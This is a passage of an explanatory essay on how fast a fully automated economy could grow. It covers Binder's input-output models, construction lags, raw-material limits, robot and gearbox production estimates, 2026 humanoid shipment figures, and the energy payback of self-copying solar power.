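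Growth is slower if the industry must also build robots to operate its machines. Suppose each machine needs one robot, which takes a tenth as much to build as the machine and lasts equally long. With the original hours, growth falls from 0.4 to 0.35. If the robot takes as much to build as the machine, growth falls to 0.15.

### The calculation for a whole economy

Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He takes the recipes from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of America's steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Fixed recipes can therefore work well for a few years, at least in an economy changing at an ordinary pace.

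The general equation has the same parts as the example:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

In the equation, *x* is the list of each industry's yearly output. *A* gives the inputs that each industry uses up, such as the steel in a car. *B* gives the buildings and equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output, and *D* gives the share of those buildings and equipment it must replace each year. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2% to 4%. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with zero consumption and exports.

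Binder adds two industries that the tables lack, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot that works almost all the time replaces about four full-time workers, who would each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing a worker also takes a share of a data centre, whether or not the job is physical. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain. That estimate implies that one server replaces about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment.

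Most plants stand idle for much of the week, so the result also depends on how many hours they run. "Emergency use" in the table means that every plant runs around the clock, as in a war, except for normal maintenance stops. The middle rows each differ from the emergency case in one way, and the last two combine several changes.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current plant use, free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
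| Current plant use, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Current plant use, with ten times that cost | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Emergency use, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Ten times the cost of robots and computing | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Twice the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Ten times the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
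| All-electric supply from nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| All-electric supply from solar panels and four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Lag of six months for buildings, five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Lag of two years for buildings, six months for equipment | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Twice the mining capital, plus lags of six months and one month | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

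If plants never stopped, the emergency figure of 0.79 would rise to 1.26. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the two.

These are growth rates for physical output, not forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would change enormously if machines made everything. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%. Robots would account for only 1.4%, and data centres for 0.5%.

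A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time at current plant use from 1.2 to 2.1 years, according to a table in Binder's essay. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but the cost of replacing labour clearly matters, even though Binder writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

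The construction lag is the time between committing resources to a factory or power plant and its first output. If an economy doubles every ten months, materials tied up in an unfinished building for two years produce nothing while the economy doubles more than twice.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a single industry whose capital would grow at a rate *k* if there were no delay. With a lag of *L* years, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

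*g* = *k* × *e*^(−*gL*)

If *k* is 0.8, a lag of six months reduces growth to 0.59, and a lag of two years reduces it to 0.38. Doubling the machines' productivity, so that *k* is 1.6, raises growth with a two-year lag only to 0.54.

The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit the materials gradually. A factory that takes a year to build has a lag of about six months. Most factories take one to two years today, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews could finish most buildings in three to six months, which would cut the lag to about three months or less.

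### How much would people consume?

Binder uses a standard economic rule to decide how much of its output a society would reinvest. If *G* is the maximum growth rate, the best growth rate for the people who consume the output is

(*G* − ρ)/η

where ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 gives 0.33, close to the 0.32 in the table.

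In the essay, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, which allows for little lag or depletion. With a maximum rate of 0.59, the same economy would double every 28 months. Consumption would grow as fast as the rest of the economy, so people who reinvested half would soon consume far more than they do today.

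### Would raw materials run out?

Oil would run short first. People have used about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and Binder estimates that 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. He estimates that constructing today's buildings and equipment took about 500 billion barrels. Constructing as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including the fuel the economy burns in the meantime. Expanding the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than remains. Binder says in his main text that oil would be largely gone once the economy had quadrupled, but in his appendix he puts the limit nearer to one doubling. Either way, the economy would reach that limit within the first few years of maximum growth.

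Natural gas would last through an eight- to tenfold expansion, and coal for much longer. Burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also models an economy that runs on electricity. Its growth rate is between 0.45 and 0.50 before lags, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that an economy dependent on solar power can't grow much faster than its power stations can reproduce themselves. At today's costs, a solar power station takes about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to build its own replacement, counting everything that goes into it.

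Binder's combined estimate of 0.59 seems too high for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. It treats depletion and the switch to clean energy together as a doubling of mining capital, which lowers growth by only 0.09, whereas his direct estimates for solar and nuclear power lower it by about 0.3. If lags reduce growth in the solar case by the same proportion as the simple formula suggests, growth is about 0.4. The consumption rule then reduces it to about 0.2, a doubling every three and a half years. Four hours of battery storage cannot keep a factory running through the night, and adding more would slow growth further, though cheaper solar panels would speed it up.

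Metals are a smaller problem. Copper is the most restrictive common metal. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would lower this to 0.37% and require 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. A tenfold expansion would lower it to 0.15% and require 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron, the main material for building machines, is also abundant. Binder expects metal depletion to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

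A scarce resource also limits growth less once people find a substitute. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the Industrial Revolution that found land rents nearly flat after 1750, even though population, wages and capital were growing quickly. The obvious explanation is that coal replaced much of what land had supplied, such as firewood and fodder.

### Could robots do all the work?

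The calculation assumes that AI-controlled robots can do the physical work of industry. Human-level AI, defined by cognitive work, does not guarantee this. Binder argues that it follows closely, because an AI that can do every remote job, including real-time control and mechanical design, can also operate a robot. In his view, the machinery is good enough but has lacked cheap, skilled control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today.

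The examples show that people can do skilled physical work by remote control, but not that it is cheap. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. His model requires a robot that costs $30,000 and works as fast as a person, almost without stopping. He estimates that humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though makers still produce them in small numbers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

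He also assumes that every industry needs about ten cents' worth of robot equipment for each dollar of yearly wages saved on physical work, whether the worker stacks boxes or repairs a chipmaking machine. The amount of computing per worker is even less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the tenfold test in the table does not reach its upper end. However, the robots don't have to be able to do every job, because the model depends on construction, mining, power and manufacturing, and hardly at all on the work of doctors, lawyers and babysitters.

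### Old recipes and dollar figures

Companies designed the production methods of 2017 around human workers at human wages. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers what would happen if they switched to other existing or past methods. An automated mine needs no offices, payroll department or driver's cabs. Removing such things raises growth to 0.88 a year, even with construction lags. Returning to older methods would also raise growth. The American economy's maximum growth rate fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017 because firms replaced workers with expensive machines. With cheap robots, a mill that needs fifty workers and less equipment could be profitable again.

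With these changes, Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This result is less secure than his first because it combines several uncertain adjustments and because he has not recalculated resource depletion for the new methods.

Using dollar data causes a different problem, because a dollar of output may include profits or brand value that no machine produced. Ireland's maximum growth rate comes out at 1.14, about twice the average of comparable countries, because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere. Binder excludes Ireland, along with Britain, where the capital data look faulty. Across the other 16 countries he checked, the rate ranges from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with an average of 0.54 when labour is free. The United States also comes out at 0.54 on this coarser data, so it is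 not an outlier.

The model treats the economy as closed, so everything that American factories import has to be made domestically, using American methods. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no outside trading partners. A single country that wanted to grow this fast would have to build the industries it lacks or keep trading with other countries.

### Would advanced chips hold everything up?

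A bottleneck inside a broad industry may also not show up in the tables. Binder's capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so a chip plant is assigned the average capital needs of its group. These averages contain little information about a step that depends on a single supplier.

Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that a shortage of these machines would limit production even if AI could do all the thinking. For example, if the stock of machines could grow by only 20% a year, the supply of the most advanced chips could not double every year for long. The paper also argues that manufacturers can reduce defects only by running real wafers through the plant, because thousands of steps interact in ways that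 nobody fully understands.

Whether this would slow the rest of industry depends on how many chips the robots need. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects lithography machines to become the ultimate limit on AI computing by 2030, possibly at 200 gigawatts a year, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). If that means new capacity each year, it is enough for about 17 million of Binder's 12-kilowatt servers. At 130 workers per server, they could do the work of 2.2 billion people, so the limit would hardly matter. But if AI needs 100 times as much computing per worker, the same chips would replace only 22 million people a year, and the chip supply would badly slow automation.

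Binder's later work accounts for some of these delays by giving chip plants and other complex facilities extra time to start up, and he still finds a growth rate of 0.68. Robots can also control their motors and sensors with older kinds of chips, which can be made without the scarcest machines. The objection is strongest for the first few years, when industry would have to expand from a handful of specialised suppliers.

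### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Binder replies that if a few tasks still need people, they would limit growth only after production had grown many times over. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers replaced by machines in the other 19 can all move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. At the growth rates in the table, this would take about four to nine years, even if the economy already had the right mix of industries. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

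The argument counters the most common form of the weak-links objection, that a small share of human work can keep growth slow. But it depends on workers being able to switch jobs. An accountant can learn to carry materials on a building site much sooner than to maintain a lithography machine. If only a tenth of the workforce can do the remaining tasks, production can only double before it runs out of qualified workers. The tasks that are hardest to automate may well also take people longest to learn, although AI instructors could shorten the training. The 20-fold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

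### Possible or likely?

In an introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". He doesn't explain why, but he is right. The maximum growth rate can be reached only if robots can do the work and their owners want to use most of the output to build more machines, and input-output tables contain no evidence about either condition.

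Binder partly accepts this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may turn out to be right. But his calculation greatly weakens the common argument that factories and raw materials would limit an automated economy's growth to a few per cent a year even if labour were almost free. In most of his cases, including the ones with expensive robots or solar power, physical output could double within about two years.

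## How long would it take to get there from today's economy?

A fully automated industry could double about once a year, but today's economy makes far too little machinery for that, and the world has only tens of thousands of humanoid robots. People will have to build the first automated factories with the machines they already have. How long that takes determines when the yearly doublings can begin.

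### People working under AI direction

Forethought expects AI to take over cognitive work before physical work. Huge quantities of recorded office work already exist, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, and real objects cause problems that software doesn't. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could watch and advise them as they work. It could also find wasted effort across a factory and coordinate hundreds of people on a building site.

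Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down. Forethought is uncertain about all three factors, and each looks high.

The factor of two for workers comes mainly from studies of variation within firms, where the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Advice can pass on a good worker's methods but not her strength or years of practice. Where a machine sets the pace of the line, a faster worker adds little. On the other hand, AI might find methods that even the best workers don't know.

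The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Part of that gap is due to newer equipment, better products and the power to charge higher prices, which better planning cannot quickly supply. Top firms may also hire better workers. If they do, multiplying the first two factors counts some of that advantage twice.

Rich countries have enough office workers to double the manual workforce, but the new workers would need machines. They could use existing machines at night and at weekends. But running every plant at emergency hours raises Binder's maximum growth rate by only about 40%, which suggests that the plants' output would rise by at most about as much.

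The production function from earlier gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. Suppose that better methods and extra workers quadruple the effective amount of labour while the stock of machines stays the same. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.6. If better organisation then triples the whole firm's output, the total gain is nearly fivefold. If it raises output by only 50%, the total gain is 2.4-fold. Steel mills would need more ore and electricity to produce more steel, so the higher figure would take years to reach.

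A gain of two to five times therefore seems more plausible than ten. It would also happen only once, because human bodies limit how productive people can become. It would matter for later growth mainly because the extra workers could build the first robot factories.

### How a small automated sector overtakes the rest

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, the second part of Binder's series, starts with a simple model of the transition. Investors use part of the existing economy's output to build an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it produces. Its capital *K* grows according to

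d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

Here *g* is the maximum growth rate, *Y* is the yearly output of the existing economy, and *f* is the fraction of that output that investors divert. The first term is growth from the sector's own output, and the second is the contribution from outside. If *Y* stays constant and the automated sector starts from nothing, then after *t* years

*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (*e^(gt)* − 1)

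Let *v* be the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The automated sector produces *K*/*v* a year, so it matches the existing economy, and total output has doubled, when *K* = *vY*. Solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*f*)

Binder puts American private investment in physical capital, including housing, at about 13% of output and treats this as a rough upper bound on *f*. With *f* at 13%, *v* at 3, close to the American figure, and *g* at 0.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors divert only 0.1% of output, it takes 12.5 years. Binder reports similar figures of five and twelve years.

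| Maximum growth rate per year | First doubling with 13% diverted | With 1% diverted | With 0.1% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 years | 12.0 years | 17.7 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.8 | 3.7 years | 6.9 years | 9.7 years |

Starting with a tenth of the investment delays the doubling by roughly the time the automated sector needs to grow tenfold, which is 3.8 years at a growth rate of 0.6. The size of the initial investment therefore matters less than one might expect. The second doubling is also much faster than the first. With 13% diverted and a growth rate of 0.6, output reaches four times its original level after 6.2 years, only 1.7 years after it first doubled.

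The model is optimistic in two ways. It assumes the existing economy's output stays constant when all of the 13% is diverted, but much of that money now replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and without it the existing economy would decay. The model also treats every dollar of investment as equally useful, but a construction firm that builds houses can't immediately switch to making machine tools.

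### Why electricity is slow to double

Binder's main model deals with the second problem by treating 71 American industries separately. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and where to add new capacity. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, so living standards don't fall, but they don't rise at first either.

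The planner's final goal makes little difference. If the aim is to have as many shoes as possible in 20 years, the best plan is still to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route.

Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. These industries are small today compared with what rapid growth requires, so the planner can give them a large share of resources. Utilities, mostly electricity, take much longer to double. They are already a substantial part of the economy, which leaves fewer resources to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Binder takes utilities as the best single measure of the economy's overall size because every industry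 uses energy.

| Utilities output | Current plant use, free labour | Current plant use, with the cost of robots and computing | Emergency use, with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of replacing workers adds only a few months, while longer operating hours save years. But in an emergency, the extra shifts would be hard to staff at first because there would be few robots. People would have to work those shifts, and this is where former office workers directed by AI could help most.

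Tearing down existing buildings for their parts hardly speeds things up. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals. People still use most of these, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, utilities would double only a few months sooner.

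China roughly doubled its electricity generation between 2002 and 2007 with human workers, which makes a doubling in four or five years easier to believe. However, China started from a lower level, and it could buy some equipment abroad, which the whole world could not do.

### Building time and saving

The times in the table assume that new plants start producing as soon as somebody pays for them. With an average construction lag of six months, the first doubling at emergency use takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4. Each month of lag adds about three months because the expansion takes several rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. New machine tools make parts for further machines, which then equip the power stations.

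People would probably also want to share in the growth. If consumption stays at today's level, the economy has to save more than 60% of its output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect any real economy to do this, so he also tests limits on saving. Each cell in the next table shows the time until utilities double, followed by the time until they quadruple. Every case assumes emergency use.

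| Maximum share of output saved | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 and 3.8 years | 4.1 and 6.0 years | 5.6 and 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and over 10 years |

Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. That seems somewhat optimistic, because an average lag of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, and many power stations take longer. The model also keeps today's mix of power stations, although solar and nuclear power need more capital. With a one-year lag, the first doubling takes about six years.

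According to Binder, the early stages could be slower than in the model because investors may take time to react and automated builders will still be learning at first. But firms will probably have automated a good deal and expanded their machine-making capacity before human-level AI arrives, which would give them a head start that the model leaves out.

The model also has a planner who knows what every industry will need years ahead. Real investors would compete with one another, and some would build the wrong things. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Most people could experience the first years of an industrial explosion as a shortage of building materials. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories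 during the boom than before it.

### How many robots could factories make?

Input-output tables can hide a shortage of one robot part. Denain and Rivière (2026) look directly at the factories and components in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, demand for them becomes almost unlimited, and ordinary human managers and workers have to expand production.

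| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a very low level, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continues, manufacturers will make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this projection much more speculative than their projections for other robots. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because companies already use them for inspection and security.

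They look at wars to see how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up production. The table compares how much yearly output multiplied before and after each shock. The last column divides the figure after the shock by the figure before it.

| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
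| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the rubber and the drones. Quadruped production now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling every five to seven months. The same method gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types.

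Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robot production could grow. Governments could order car makers to build tanks, and the car makers already had the buildings, machine tools and workers. Companies don't have to obey such orders in peacetime, but robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to investors than any product in the table. Rubber was an almost new industry, and it took four years to grow from near zero even with wartime urgency and government money.

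### Factories and gearboxes

Robot makers could not expand much beyond current trends until new factories opened. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new plant takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the West takes six to ten months.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take surprisingly few factories. Based on the planned output of a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics, it would require about 110 million square feet of floor space. Denain and Rivière compare this to 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so workers could train while the plants were being built.

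A shortage of gearboxes is more serious. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a precision gearbox, or reducer, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as the hips, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. Another type is common in elbows, and the two million made each year are also enough for 500,000 humanoids, at four per robot.

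Half a million is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but making that many would take every suitable gearbox, and other machines need them too. If other makers matched the dexterous hands of Tesla's Optimus, which have about 50 actuators each, the number of gearboxes per robot could triple or more. Simple grippers may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, though. Other parts would run short only at higher volumes. Current supplies of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motors for 4.5 million, while cameras are plentiful.

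Gearboxes are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to quadruple by 2030 in any case, and think strong demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

They then estimate production at the end of 2030 if the demand shock comes at the end of 2027.

| Robots made per year | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
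|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures account for makers spending much of 2028 building factories, which would leave only about two years of production at full speed.

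### Where the two studies meet

At emergency use, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production, so comparing the two means adding up the years. They estimate that humanoid production will be 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If it grows steadily from there to between five and ten million a year at the end of 2030, then doubles in the fourth year, factories will have made a total of 12 to 22 million.

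The totals are similar, but Binder's covers only the United States, while Denain and Rivière's covers the whole world. If every country expanded as fast as the United States does in Binder's model, the world would produce several times as many robots as Denain and Rivière's count allows. Binder's model may therefore be too fast in the early years, when individual parts and the first factories matter most.

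If each robot did the work of four people, Binder's figure, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people, about half the American workforce. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts a robot's power use at about one kilowatt, so the whole fleet would use about 20 gigawatts, or around 4% of average American electricity consumption. The mines, mills and factories where the robots worked would need much more.

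Binder concludes that making robots is not a significant constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials. Denain and Rivière do not examine whether there would be enough electricity or steel, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots and AI that manages the expansion. Those omissions matter little in the first two or three years but a great deal afterwards. Their study is therefore more useful for the start of the expansion, and Binder's for the period after gearbox makers have caught up.

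### Robots in 2026

Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global in GDN Online. Shipments doubled roughly every six months, in line with the earlier trend. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped 8,400 and 5,900 of these, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

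Counts and forecasts differ a good deal. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, while Epoch AI's count was 16,000. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports Omdia's count and a Morgan Stanley forecast that China would sell about 28,000 in 2026. Chinese makers had shipped about two-thirds of that number by the end of June. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 worldwide for the full year. If production kept doubling every six months from that level, it would reach today's gearbox limit about a year and a half later.

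Market researchers expect growth to slow instead. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 10 to 20 times higher because, unlike the market researchers, they assume robots become able to do most manual work.

Individual factories can increase production quickly. The American company Figure says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. The hourly rate is probably a recent peak, since the roughly 350 robots it had delivered would take only 350 hours to make at that rate.

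Few of these machines do the work that an industrial expansion needs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1* finds that entertainment, research and collecting training data made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two figures may be compatible, because a robot that performs at a paid event counts as commercial. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* reports that a growing share of Unitree's customers are commercial, and that most of these seem to use the robots for dancing.

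Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But doing a task in a demonstration is easier than doing it all day without help. A 2026 assessment by Epoch AI finds that the robots in commercial use mostly do simpler jobs, such as warehouse picking and delivery, that purpose-built systems already do well. For harder tasks, developers still have to train the AI on data from that task, and even then the results are not reliable enough for widespread use. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics has shown the required reliability in some specific applications but not in a general-purpose robot.

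Human-level AI might close this gap quickly by controlling the robots better. If it does, the four to six years until electricity doubles would begin soon after such AI arrives. If capable robots arrive three years after the AI, the doubling would be delayed by up to three years, although people directed by AI could use that time to build power stations and gearbox factories.

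## Would growth keep accelerating, and where would it stop?

An automated industry that never changed its methods would keep doubling about once a year until it ran out of some resource. But engineers would keep improving the machines. If they found a way to build a whole factory, robots included, with half the labor and materials, the factory could copy itself in half the time, and the growth rate would double.

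### How quickly would machines get cheaper?

The unit cost of many products falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, the cost halves after about three doublings. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it collected figures for other sectors.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
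|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Five may be too low an upper limit, since three of the sectors can need ten doublings. Robots are also a small part of what has to be copied, so cheaper robots would change little unless buildings, machine tools and power stations became cheaper too. Forethought concedes that one slowly improving kind of capital could hold back the rest.

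The cause of falling costs is also unclear. When production grows steadily for decades, a cost that falls with each doubling of production looks the same as one that falls with each passing year. If research done in those years caused most of the decline, reaching the same production in less time would reduce costs by less, unless AI also did the research. Forethought takes its figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which relates improvement to research effort rather than production.

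### Infinite growth in six years?

Suppose the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings of output, and the first doubling takes *T* years. The first *n* doublings take *nT* years, the next *n* take half as long, and so on. The total is

*nT* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*nT*

With *n* at 3 and *T* at one year, all later growth fits into six years.

| Years since the start | Output compared with the start | Next doubling takes |
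|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months |
| 4.5 | 64 times | 3 months |
| 5.25 | 512 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 5.6 | 4,096 times | 3 weeks |
| 6 | infinite | no time |

If the rate rises a little with every doubling instead of jumping after every third, the total is *T*/(1 − 2^(−1/*n*)), or 4.8 years.

The calculation shows how strongly small improvements compound, but it can't be a prediction, because infinite output is impossible. It assumes that costs keep halving at the same pace forever and that new factories start up without delay, and at least one assumption has to fail before output becomes infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their work.

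Construction lags alone would prevent infinite growth. With a three-month lag, an industry that would otherwise grow at a rate of 2 a year grows at only 1.4. Making the machines ten times as productive raises the rate only to 5.3, a doubling every seven weeks.

### Faster methods that already exist

Some of the acceleration needs no new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers removing offices and other things that only people need, along with three less certain changes.

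The first is better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between plants, because the rest reflects prices, location and errors in the data.

The second is to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine is then a negligible part of industry for almost all of its working life, so the extra material that makes it last is mostly wasted.

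The third change is to use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace. Together with removing offices, these changes bring growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, after accounting for construction lags.

A separate calculation lets 97 industries choose among American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With better management and shorter-lived equipment, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84. The figure is 1.12 in the more secure version, which compares only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, and removes only the costs of having people on site. The top of each range relies on Claude's guesses, unsupported by measurements, about how much lighter engineers could make each type of equipment.

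Binder thinks existing and past methods can't raise growth much further. They would roughly halve *T*, reducing the six years in the example to three, but only once.

### How fast could a power supply copy itself?

For new technology, Binder looks for a physical limit in the time a power supply takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it generates that energy in ten days. The number of these panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it doubles every seven days at best.

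*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a solar power system designed to be copied quickly. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year instead of 25. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and transmission lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. If making the materials takes as much energy as it does today, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days.

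Thermodynamics also sets a minimum energy for making each material from what nature provides. If every material were made with that minimum, the payback time would fall to about three days. Some heavy industries have little room to improve, since the world's best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum.

The factories that make the panels, batteries and cables need energy too. Counting that energy and the time it takes to build the factories, the power supply could double every 16 days at best. With other versions of the design, doubling takes between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain.

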